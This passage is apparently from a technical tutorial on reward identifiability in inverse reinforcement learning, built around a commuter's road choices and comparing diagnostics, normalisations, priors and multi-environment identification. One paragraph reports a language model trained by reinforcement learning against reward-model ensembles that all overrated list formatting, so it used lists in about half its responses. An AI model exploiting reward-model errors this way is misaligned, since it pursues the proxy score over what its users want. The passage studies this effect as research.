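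Small eigenvalues also arise when the expert's actions have little influence on a feature. If choosing the left road raises the chance of reaching the park by w, the log-odds contain wθ₂, and the curvature is p(1 − p)w². Cutting w to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of trips needed by a hundred, whereas making a situation ten times rarer multiplies it by about ten. For a commuter who goes left half the time, estimating θ₂ by maximum likelihood with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 trips if w is 1 and 40,000 if w is 0.1. If w is 0.01, it takes 4 million trips, more than she could make in a lifetime, even though θ₂ is identified.

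## Test whether an error will shrink with more demonstrations

The commuter's environment is small enough to analyse by hand. Someone who has trained a reward on a real task may have a neural network with millions of parameters, and may know the transition probabilities too poorly for the rank test. That person can still learn a good deal by refitting the reward under controlled changes:

1. Refit on growing samples, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations. At each size, fit twice, with different demonstrations and a different random starting point. Plot the loss on held-out demonstrations (minus their average log-likelihood) beside the distance between the two learned rewards.
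2. Resample the demonstrations, but keep the starting point and the regulariser fixed. A regulariser is a penalty added to the loss, usually to keep the weights small.
3. Keep the demonstrations fixed and vary the starting point, the regulariser or, in a Bayesian method, the prior.
4. Plan with each learned reward in a simulation of the environment where the reward will be used, and compare the resulting behaviour.

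The table gives the pattern to expect when one kind of error dominates and training has run to the end.

| Comparison | Estimation variance | Approximation error | Reward ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing samples, random starts | Held-out loss and reward distance both fall | Reward distance falls, but held-out loss levels off above that of a richer class | Held-out loss reaches its best value, but reward distance levels off above zero |
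| New samples, same start | Rewards scatter, less so with more data | Rewards settle on the best fit in the class | No scatter along unidentified directions |
| Same sample, new starts, regularisers or priors | Little scatter | Little scatter | Scatter that does not shrink with more data |
| Simulated change | Behaviour differs between samples, less so with more data | Behaviour agrees but may be wrong | Behaviour differs between starts if the change involves an unidentified direction |
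| Do more demonstrations help? | Yes | No, the class needs other features | No |

Each comparison can mislead if the analyst runs it alone.

### Growing samples

By 10,000 trips, the commuter's held-out loss is on average within 0.0001 of its minimum whether the class contains θ₁ and θ₂ or θ₁ and θ₃. With random starting weights (standard deviation 1), the average squared distance between two fits falls from 1.14 at 100 trips to 0.011 at 10,000 for the class with θ₃, but only from 2.10 to 2.00 for the class with θ₂.

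Approximation error appears in the loss instead. If the commuter likes the left road less after dark, with θ₃ = −1, the loss for a class with only θ₁ levels off at 0.492. Adding θ₃ lowers it to 0.474. The analyst has to fit the richer class to detect the error, because a loss of 0.492 could also come from a commuter whose choices are hard to predict.

Cross-validation repeatedly fits the reward to part of the record and scores it on the rest, so it uses only the loss. It cannot rank (2, 0) above (1, 1), because they have the same loss on every split of every possible record.

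A penalty can create the appearance of a preference. Suppose the observer penalises the sum of squared weights. For a total weight of 2, the penalty is 2² = 4 in the class with θ₁ alone, but only 1² + 1² = 2 in the class with both weights when they are equal. The same penalty therefore shrinks the total less in the larger class. Cross-validation might favour that class for this reason, which is not evidence of a preference about parks.

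The plot of reward distances can also mislead. If every fit starts from (0, 0), the average squared distance for the class with θ₂ is 9.52/n, which falls towards zero as n grows, just as it would for estimation variance.

The choice of distance also matters. Developers often train reward models for language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The fit depends only on the difference between the two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt therefore doesn't change the fit. They fixed these constants with a small penalty before combining models.

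It is safe to ignore such constants when the reward will only be used to compare responses to the same prompt. If the transitions may change, ignoring all potential shaping is unsafe, because the distance between (2, 0) and (0, 2) would be zero even though opposite roads are optimal under the two rewards after the destinations swap.

### Resampling the demonstrations

The bootstrap is the usual way to resample. It draws a new sample of the same size from the original demonstrations, at random and with replacement, then refits the reward. The spread of the fitted rewards over many refits estimates the sampling error.

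From a fixed start at (0, 0), the commuter's estimates scatter along the direction (1, 1) but not along (1, −1), which is why the interval for θ₁ was so narrow around the wrong value. The true value, 2, is 6.5 standard errors from the estimate with 100 trips and 65 with 10,000, so more data makes the error bars more misleading.

The next table compares two fits that differ in only one respect. The random starts again have a standard deviation of 1.

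| Weights in the class | What differs between the fits | Average squared distance, n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ and θ₃ | Sample | 1.14 | 0.011 |
| θ₁ and θ₃ | Start | 0 | 0 |
| θ₁ and θ₂ | Sample | 0.095 | 0.00095 |
| θ₁ and θ₂ | Start | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An analyst who only resampled 100 trips would see a squared distance 12 times smaller for the class with θ₂ than for the class with θ₃, even though the total reward error is more than three times as large for the class with θ₂.

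Ensembles fail in the same way when their members share a starting rule. An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Ten fits that all start from (0, 0) will each end with two equal weights, whatever samples they use. After the destinations swap, each fit predicts that the commuter goes left 50% of the time, when the correct figure is 88.1%. Because the fits all agree, the measured uncertainty is zero.

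### Keeping the data and changing the start

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used this comparison to study underspecification. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that predict equally well on held-out data. They retrained models with different random seeds on the same data, confirmed that the held-out scores matched, and then tested the models on changed inputs.

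One of their examples has the same structure as the commuter example. In a standard model of an epidemic, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually. Fits that started from different values of D matched the early cases equally well, yet predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The distribution of starting values also strongly affected the distribution of forecasts.

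The scatter between fits is therefore not a confidence interval. For the commuter, the root-mean-square distance between two fits along (1, −1) is √2 times the standard deviation of the starting weights. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives a distance of only 0.014, which an analyst could mistake for agreement. Multiplying the starting weights by ten multiplies this distance by ten but does not affect the fits in directions that the data determines. D'Amour and colleagues describe variation between seeds as a conservative indicator because different seeds reach only some of the models that fit.

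A regulariser can remove all the scatter. Even a small penalty on θ₁² + θ₂² makes every start lead to equal weights. The analyst then needs to vary the penalty. With plenty of data and a weak penalty on θ₁² + 4θ₂² instead, the estimate is close to (1.6, 0.4), and the predictions barely change.

IQ-Learn, which estimates long-run values and derives the reward from them, needs this check. According to *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a page in econirl's software documentation, adding any function of the state to those values doesn't change the fit to behaviour. The choice of reward then depends only on the regulariser, so a hundred random starts could produce the same reward even though a different regulariser would change it.

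Changing the starting value can also make an error look permanent when more data would remove it. If 0.1% of the commuter's trips are at night, a record of 100 trips has a 90% chance of containing none. Fitting then leaves θ₃ at its starting value, and the average squared distance between two fits is 2, the same as for θ₂. With 100,000 trips, the record would contain about 100 at night and the starting value would no longer matter. An analyst can recognise this case by repeating the comparison on a sample large enough to include the rare state.

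Unfinished training also causes false alarms. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads (final linear layers) on one frozen language model, using the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. On each of four test sets, the ten scores for a response had a median variance above 3.81. The score difference between preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads did not differ only by constants.

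Banerjee and colleagues attribute this spread to limited data and random variation in training, and model it as independent noise centred on the true reward. But every head learned from the same pairs, so the spread does not measure how the estimate would vary with a new sample. Noise in the starting point also need not be centred on the true reward. The commuter's random starts average to (1, 1), while the true reward is (2, 0).

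Because the usual loss for preference pairs is convex in the weights of a linear layer, heads trained to its minimum could differ only along directions where the loss is flat. These heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may come from stopping early. Training them for longer would show how much.

Randomness in the hardware can also make two runs differ. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on collecting preference data, reward models' benchmark scores varied across seeds by about 0.011 overall but by 0.072 on a subset that tests ties. In a check for hardware randomness, scores on ties varied by only 0.008, which ruled out hardware as the main cause. The seed controlled both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

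It can be hard to tell whether an error will shrink with more demonstrations, as a study of human behaviour shows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports rewards learned from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving task. The method extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to people who look only a limited distance ahead. Three training runs on the pedestrian data had similar accuracy, correctly predicting between 64.3% and 65.1% of held-out actions, but the rewards from different runs had a correlation of only about 0.80. On the driving data, the correlation was about 0.87.

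Ambiguity may not explain why the rewards differed when the predictions were almost equal. The new method omits the standard adversarial method's shaping term. Without that term, by the derivation in econirl, the reward at exact convergence should equal the logarithm of the expert's policy, which the policy determines uniquely. If shaping caused the disagreement, the standard method should have been less consistent than the new one. It was less consistent on the driving task, with a correlation of 0.83, but more consistent on the pedestrian task, at about 0.85.

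Training had probably not reached the best fit either. A model that simply copied the participants predicted 68.9% of pedestrian actions. Kim and colleagues' results show that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar rewards, but they don't establish how much the rewards would still differ after better training.

### Posteriors that narrow when they should not

A Bayesian method returns a posterior, a probability distribution over rewards that combines a prior with the data. In principle, the posterior should reveal ambiguity without refitting. Suppose the observer gives each of the commuter's weights an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference θ₁ − θ₂ then has a prior standard deviation of 1.41. Her trips depend only on the sum of the weights, which is independent of the difference under this prior, so the standard deviation of the difference stays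 at 1.41 however many trips the observer sees.

Common summaries can hide this. The posterior standard deviation of θ₁ alone falls from 1 to about 0.71, because the trips reveal the sum, and then stops falling. The log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the posterior's volume, falls from 0 to about −7.7 after 10,000 trips and keeps falling as data arrives. A distribution can lose almost all its volume by narrowing in one direction while staying just as wide in another.

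Approximating the posterior makes the problem worse. An exact posterior over many weights takes a lot of computation, so analysts often use a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that when the exact posterior is a correlated normal distribution, a mean-field normal approximation always underestimates the variances of individual weights.

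Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, illustrate the problem with a regression in which two inputs are always equal, which gives the same geometry as the commuter's two features. For a normal posterior with covariance Σ, the approximation assigns weight p the variance

d_p = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)_pp

This is the variance that weight p would have if all the other weights were known. For the commuter with 10,000 trips, it is about 1/(1 + 0.105 × 10,000), or 0.00095. The approximation therefore gives θ₁ a standard deviation of 0.031, whereas the exact posterior gives 0.71. It also shrinks the standard deviation of θ₁ − θ₂ from 1.41 to 0.044, although the trips contain no information about that difference.

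In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used this kind of approximation to infer the reward behind a language model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier had made the expert model less toxic. Each demonstration paired the expert's continuation of a prompt with the original model's. The reward was linear in fixed text features, with an independent normal prior on each weight. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

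For a model with about a billion parameters, a single round of inference gave a log-determinant of −196, while the five-round procedure gave −897. Accuracy at telling the expert's text from the original model's was nearly the same, at 76.0% and 75.2% respectively. These figures are not enough to establish Bou and colleagues' conclusion that the sequential procedure reduced non-identifiability. In the commuter example, the exact log-determinant falls even though one direction stays unidentified, and a mean-field approximation can also shrink along that direction. Splitting the same data into rounds does not change an exact posterior, so if both procedures used the same pairs, the gap in log-determinant must come from the approximation or its training.

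The experiment with learned behaviour is stronger evidence that the reward is useful. Fine-tuning the original model on the first round's reward produced broken, evasive text. Fine-tuning it on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as using the true reward did, and kept the text fluent. But the first round used only a fifth of the pairs, so falling estimation variance would explain the improvement equally well.

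Changing the prior would test ambiguity more directly. If the commuter's prior has mean (1, −1) instead of (0, 0), the posterior mean approaches (2, 0) instead of (1, 1) as the observer records more trips, so more data won't remove the difference. When the exact posterior is normal, a mean-field approximation has the same mean, so this comparison works even if its widths are wrong.

### Simulating the change

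Scatter in the reward matters only if it affects the intended use. Suppose the observer fits the commuter's weights to unlimited trips, using many random starts with a standard deviation of 1. Every fit predicts 88.1% left turns on the original roads. In a simulation with the destinations swapped, the log-odds are θ₁ − θ₂, which varies from fit to fit. About a third of the fits then predict less than 20% or more than 80% left turns.

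Simulating a different change could miss the problem. All the fits give the same correct prediction for the effect of a toll on the left road, but this agreement is not evidence about the swap. The simulated change should therefore match the intended use as closely as possible, including its transition probabilities.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar contrast among 50 copies of an image classifier trained with different random seeds. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The average fell because the images were harder, but the larger standard deviation shows that performance on the original test did not determine how the copies would behave on pixelated images.

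Using a reward model can change the text it has to score, because a language model trained or selected for high reward produces text unlike the text in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Accuracy on held-out data differed little between these models, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 outputs, their picks differed more than half the time in both summarisation and dialogue tasks.

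Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more and overrated the same outputs. Averaging five reward models reduced the harm, especially when their pretraining differed. On the summarisation task, outputs chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat unselected outputs 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models.

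Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses were in list format. After reinforcement learning against the average of five reward models with different pretraining, the language model used lists in about half of its responses. All five reward models gave lists higher rewards, so comparing them did not reveal the error. Agreement between fits in a simulation is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the fits could have differed, though disagreement is still a reason not to rely on more demonstrations of the same kind.

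## Choose among rewards the data cannot separate

Suppose two fits have the same held-out loss but recommend opposite roads after the swap. The navigation app still needs one pair of weights. If the observer cannot get a different kind of data, they must add an assumption to choose a pair. Skalse and Abate expect this to be the usual situation, because they think nobody can fully eliminate ambiguity except perhaps in very narrow domains.

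### A smaller class

The simplest assumption is that one of the weights is zero. Suppose the commuter likes the road and the park equally, so her true weights are (1, 1), and the observer's class contains only θ₁. The class fits her trips perfectly, and the estimate of θ₁ converges to 2 as the number of trips grows. This gives the weights (2, 0), each of which is wrong by 1, so the squared error is 2.

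This error is hard to notice because the restriction that causes it also hides the signs of ambiguity. With θ₁ alone, every starting point leads to the same estimate, the posterior narrows to a point, and the rank test detects no unidentified direction.

After the destinations swap, the small class predicts that she goes left 88.1% of the time, but she actually goes left 50% of the time. An app that used these weights would not make her worse off, because both roads are now worth 1 to her, but a city that used them to forecast traffic would be badly wrong.

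The demonstrations cannot rule out this restriction, because the class can still produce the same policies without θ₂. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the commuter saying she never visits the park.

### The state-only restriction in practice

The best-known restriction in machine learning lets the reward depend only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the adversarial method described earlier, which learns such a reward alongside a separate shaping term. They justified the restriction with two theorems, both of which assume that the true reward depends only on the state. The first is that if chains of links connect all the states, behaviour determines this reward up to a constant, so the learned reward gives the right behaviour under all transition probabilities. The second is that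 only a state-only reward can give the right behaviour under all transition probabilities.

The first theorem holds in deterministic environments but fails when outcomes are random, as the earlier example with states A, B and C shows.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings. The first used small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. The state-only method recovered the true reward up to a constant, and planning with it under new transition probabilities gave optimal behaviour. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the method learned a shaped reward, and planning with that reward under the new probabilities did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

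In the second setting, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze whose wall moved between training and testing. It did so consistently only with the state-only adversarial method. With rewards that could depend on the action, it took its old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third used a simulated four-legged robot that runs forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two of its front legs, so it needed a new gait. The scores are averages over five runs:

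| What the robot used | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| A state-only reward from the adversarial method | 130.3 |
| A state-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| A policy copied from the intact robot | −58.8 |

The robot crawled forwards with the state-only reward but not with copying. However, it scored only 41% of what it scored with the true reward, and we cannot tell from these numbers whether ambiguity, approximation error or unfinished training caused the gap.

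The restriction can also make imitation worse even when the environment stays the same. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, the adversarial method scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on the action and 891.9 when it could not. The expert scored 1,811.2. Approximation error would produce such a drop, although the drop was much smaller on the other three tasks.

Several later researchers found that rewards from this method transferred poorly in some settings. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithm used during training. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions into a single matrix P, and argue that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1. They conclude that the method's design is sound because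 large random matrices meet this condition with high probability. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from its current policy, then planning in the new environment with one that reuses old data. They report that this combination transfers much better.

Their rank condition does not guarantee that behaviour reveals the reward. If actions have no effect on what happens next, an expert whose reward depends only on the state has no reason to prefer any action, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Yet P − I still has rank |S| − 1 whenever every state can eventually lead to every other. Behaviour reveals the reward through differences between the effects of actions, and averaging over actions removes those differences. Better training may well improve transfer, but their argument does not rule out ambiguity as a cause of the failures.

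*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same rank condition, so the same objection applies. But the paper correctly states that Fu and colleagues' condition can hold without determining the reward.

### Normalisation

Economists usually settle the matter by convention. A common one sets the reward for a reference action, such as not buying anything, to zero in every state. Hao and colleagues write this and several other conventions in a single form. The analyst chooses an anchor policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires that

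Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

When g is zero, a μ that always takes the reference action gives the economists' convention, and a μ that picks every action equally often makes the rewards in each state sum to zero.

For a given μ, each g determines exactly one compatible reward, and every compatible reward corresponds to some g. The function g has one value per state, which matches the number of reward values that a soft-optimal expert's policy leaves undetermined. Choosing g therefore supplies exactly the information missing from the demonstrations.

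For the commuter, this information is how much she likes the park. Her only action at the park is to arrive, so g(park) is her reward for arriving, θ₂. Setting it to zero by convention assumes that she does not care about the park, and the estimate becomes (2, 0). Setting it to 2 gives (0, 2).

Many machine-learning methods normalise without an explicit rule. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note that popular algorithms either use a heuristic, such as Ng and Russell's, or let the optimiser break ties. Choosing the smallest-norm estimate is also a normalisation.

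The next table compares three rules that fit any record of the commuter's trips equally well. The last three columns give each rule's squared reward error with unlimited trips, for three possible true pairs of weights.

| Rule | Weights | Predicted left turns after the swap | Truth (2, 0) | Truth (1, 1) | Truth (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₂ = 0 | (2, 0) | 88.1% | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Smallest norm | (1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
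| θ₁ = 0 | (0, 2) | 11.9% | 8 | 2 | 0 |

With 10,000 trips, an observer who sets θ₂ to zero gets a 95% interval of about 87.4% to 88.7% for left turns after the swap. One who sets θ₁ to zero gets about 11.3% to 12.6% from the same trips. Each interval correctly measures sampling error under its own rule, but at most one can contain the true figure.

The choice of rule has no effect on some predictions, such as the response to a toll of known size. It may also matter little when the environment changes slightly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to local changes in the transition probabilities, which do not include a full swap of the destinations.

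### Transfer once the normalisation is fixed

Hao and colleagues take the normalisation as given. Transfer then becomes "a standard statistical problem", because the only remaining task is to estimate the chosen reward and plan with it. If the chosen reward is the true one, more data removes all the error.

The modular procedure estimates the reward and then plans as if that estimate were exact, while the coupled procedure estimates the reward and plans jointly.

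To estimate the reward, the learner looks for a function q that satisfies

q = u + γPq

Here u combines the logarithm of the expert's policy with g, and Pq is the average of q at the next step if the agent follows the anchor policy. The normalised reward for action a in state s is q(s, a), minus the average of q in s under the anchor policy, plus g(s).

A fitted function q̂ will not satisfy this equation exactly. Let b = u + γPq̂ − q̂ be the amount by which it fails. The modular procedure carries the resulting error into the reward and from there into the plan. But b also contains the information needed to correct it, since

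q = q̂ + (I − γP)⁻¹b

The coupled procedure makes this correction to a first approximation. It cannot correct for errors in the estimated transition probabilities, which affect both procedures. The main analysis also treats the expert's policy as known.

Hao and colleagues tested the procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The new environment differed from the old one in its transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature. The reference action was to give no treatment. In the hardest case, the learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one. The table gives averages over ten data sets and ten training seeds at the lowest temperature. The offset version starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction to it.

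| Measure | Modular | Coupled | Coupled, offset version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in action values | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Squared error in state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.6 |
| Value lost by the resulting policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Coupling cut the error in state values to about a twelfth but reduced the policy's lost value by only about 2%. A policy depends on the differences between actions in the same state, so most of the value error was probably the same for every action. The offset version had more than three times the reward error of the modular procedure but gave a slightly better policy. Hao and colleagues trace its reward error to poor estimates for the no-treatment action, which affect every other reward because that action is the reference.

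The table measures all of these errors against the normalised reward, so the experiment does not test whether the normalisation is right.

### Sparse and low-rank rewards

Another option is to prefer the simplest reward that fits, often by using an L1 penalty. This adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and tends to set unneeded weights to zero. It does not separate the commuter's possible rewards, because |θ₁| + |θ₂| is 2 for (2, 0), (0, 2) and every pair on the line between them.

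Changing the units breaks the tie arbitrarily. If the observer records the park feature as 2 instead of 1, a weight of 1 on the park explains her trips as well as a weight of 2 on the road, so the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the park. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights does not depend on the units, but it rules out (1, 1), which may be the truth, and still leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2) tied.

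Simplicity is more informative when one reward has to explain many choices. Shehab and colleagues study tasks in which the reward may change from step to step, and look for a compatible reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It extends each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the expert's policy throughout, then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. If several rewards achieve that number, the algorithm returns one of them.

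They tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and a true reward that changed five times. Given the expert's exact policy, it found all five changes for each of ten random rewards. With recorded runs it needed a very large sample:

| Recorded runs | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

When data is scarce, the margins of error are wide enough for a reward with fewer changes to fit, so the algorithm finds too few changes and never too many. This error is estimation variance, and it shrinks with data. But if the true reward drifted slightly at every step, a reward with fewer changes might explain the policy equally well, and more runs would not expose the mistaken assumption that the reward changes rarely.

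Shehab and colleagues' second method assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few features, which it must also learn. Minimising the number of features directly is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, a convex substitute. In their experiment the true reward had two features, a home and a source of water, with weights that drifted over time.

They learned the reward on an open grid and planned with it on two altered grids, one with added walls and one with "sticky" cells that usually held the agent in place. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it gave to the actions of an agent with the true reward. With walls, the learned reward scored −1.252, the true reward −1.250, and a standard maximum-entropy method −1.324. With sticky cells, the learned reward scored −1.244, the true reward −1.222, and the standard method −1.328. Part of the standard method's lower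 score must be due to approximation error, because its reward could not change over time. The experiment was also set up to satisfy the low-rank assumption, so it shows how well the method works when that assumption holds.

### Averages over the compatible rewards

An observer with no reason to prefer one compatible reward might choose the reward whose largest possible error in the intended use is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli do in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They give the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always speed, or only when late. The safest prediction of the driver's speed on a day with time to spare is 75 km/h, which is off by 25 either way, while predicting 50 or 100 risks an error of 50. Neither explanation predicts 75, so the observer knows that the safest reward is false.

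Lazzati and Metelli prove that this choice can at most halve the worst-case error when the error measure behaves like an ordinary distance. If the commuter's weights cannot be negative, the share of left turns after the swap lies between 11.9% and 88.1%. Predicting 50% limits the error to 38.1 percentage points, compared with 76.2 for predicting either end of the range.

When the aim is to plan, a good choice of reward can do better than this and remove the error completely. Suppose the commuter is strictly optimal and always goes left. Weights of (0, 0) are compatible with her trips, but an app that plans with them might take the right road. An app that plans with (2, 0) goes left, which is optimal on the original roads under every compatible pair.

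Lazzati and Metelli also ran a small simulation of a road with three kinds of object, a ball, a square and a triangle, whose true rewards were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner had six pieces of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons, and had to estimate how much better it is to keep steering left than right. The true difference was 0.39. Rewards consistent with the evidence gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the method returned the midpoint, 0.20.

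The midpoint has the right sign, but the range includes zero, so the evidence does not establish which policy is better. The chosen reward also wrongly ranks the square above the triangle. The range is more useful than the midpoint here because it shows how large the error could be.

The observer can also average over the compatible rewards instead of guarding against the worst case. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that planning with the average reward is enough, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The average depends on how the observer weights the compatible rewards. The paper proves that even treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can make some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen a demonstration.

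Their alternative gives every policy the same weight in the original environment. For a soft-optimal expert, it does this by limiting each state's long-run value to between −C and C and treating all values in that range as equally likely. The compatible rewards differ only in these values, which average to zero, so the average reward is proportional to log π.

For the commuter, the long-run value of the park is θ₂. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between −C and C, its average is zero, and the average weights are (2, 0). If the observer instead treats each weight as equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, the compatible pairs run from (0, 2) to (2, 0) and average (1, 1). After the swap, she goes left 88.1% of the time under the first average and 50% under the second. The averages differ because the first approach spreads probability evenly over the park's long-run value, while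 the second spreads it evenly over each weight. The choice matters when the environment changes, and Lazzati and Metelli note that their weighting may no longer be even then.

They prove how many runs are enough to estimate the average reward. Take an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, where each run has at least a 10% chance of visiting any given state and the expert takes every action at least 5% of the time. For a soft-optimal expert, about 34 million runs guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every estimated reward value is within 0.1 of the average reward. For a strictly optimal expert, 77 runs give the average reward exactly. In both cases, the true reward may be far from the average.

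In their simulations, an expert moved around a 10 × 10 grid, and the new environment reversed the direction of every arrow action. Planning with the average reward produced much the same behaviour as copying how often the expert took each action in each state. This is reasonable if the expert likes the actions themselves, but if the expert was heading for a particular cell, repeating the same actions with reversed controls leads away from it.

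### Priors learned from other tasks

The weights on the compatible rewards can also come from data about other people or tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is known. The method needs no formula for how people choose, so it can also learn from clumsy demonstrations or gestures.

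Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the method is "asymptotically Bayes-optimal" if the training examples come from the same distribution as the new case and the model is flexible enough to represent the best prediction. As the number of examples grows, the predicted reward then converges to the posterior mean, which is the average reward of everyone who behaves in the observed way. Planning with this average gives the highest expected reward possible with this information. Any one person's true reward can still be far from the average.

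Suppose the training data covers many commuters who go left 88.1% of the time, and 90% of them have weights (2, 0) while 10% have (0, 2). The posterior mean is (1.8, 0.2). Its squared error is 0.08 for a commuter who likes the road and 6.48 for one who likes the park, for an average of 0.72. The smallest-norm estimate has an average error of 2, and no estimate based on the same information has an average below 0.72. If the two groups were equally common, the posterior mean would be (1, 1) and its average error would also be 2.

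Unlike a normalisation, the 90% is a fact about the population that the observer can check, but someone has to know the other commuters' rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments used simulated robot tasks and simulated human mistakes, with rewards known by design. They accept that knowing the rewards is unrealistic for most complex tasks, and suggest that people could label goals or rewards instead.

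The population also has to match the new commuter. If the new commuter comes from a town where only 10% like the road and 90% like the park, the same estimate of (1.8, 0.2) has an average squared error of 5.84, almost three times that of the smallest-norm estimate. Recording more of the new commuter's trips would not reveal the problem, because commuters in both towns go left equally often.

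## Collect demonstrations from an environment that differs

The observer can also replace the assumption with evidence by watching the commuter in a different environment. Suppose the city swaps the destinations and the observer records her choices again. Her log-odds of going left were θ₁ + θ₂ on the original roads and are now θ₁ − θ₂. If both equal 2, adding the two equations gives θ₁ = 2 and subtracting them gives θ₂ = 0.

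### Why a second environment helps

A change to the weights goes undetected only if it leaves behaviour the same in both environments. On the original roads, the unidentified direction is (1, −1). After the swap it is (1, 1), because raising the weights on the left road and the park by the same amount raises the reward of both roads equally. No nonzero change lies along both directions, so no ambiguity remains. With more weights, the directions that stay unidentified are those unidentified in both environments.

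The same argument works when the reward may be any function of state and action. Each environment's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, so the same reward has two expressions:

λ log π₁(a | s) + f₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′ | s, a) f₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + f₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′ | s, a) f₂(s′)

The observer knows both policies, so these are linear equations in the unknown values f₁ and f₂. Each state adds one equation per action and two unknowns, so 100 states with 4 actions give 400 equations in 200 unknowns. One number always stays free, because adding a constant c to every reward only raises f₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and f₂ by c/(1 − γ₂). Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if nothing else stays free. They prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, if some reward explains both.

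Rolland and colleagues turned this definition into a rank condition that an analyst can check. Let B₁ and B₂ be the shaping matrices of the two environments, built as in the rank test for one environment. The policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

rank [B₁ B₂] = 2|S| − 1

For a linear reward class with d features and feature matrix Φ, the analyst computes the rank of a larger matrix:

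| | f₁ | f₂ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block of rows | B₁ | B₂ | 0 |
| Second block of rows | B₁ | 0 | Φ |

The rank must be 2|S| + d, or one less if the features can express a constant reward. The commuter problem has three states and two weights, which gives a matrix with eight rows and eight columns. With the original and swapped roads, the rank is 8, so the choices determine both weights. If the second environment repeats the first, the rank is 7.

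A second discount factor can do the same job as a second set of roads. The commuter travels the road before she reaches the park, so if she discounted her arrival by half, her log-odds would be θ₁ + 0.5θ₂. In general, if only the discount factor differs, two rewards can both fit only if

f₁ − f₂ = P_a (γ₁f₁ − γ₂f₂) for every action a

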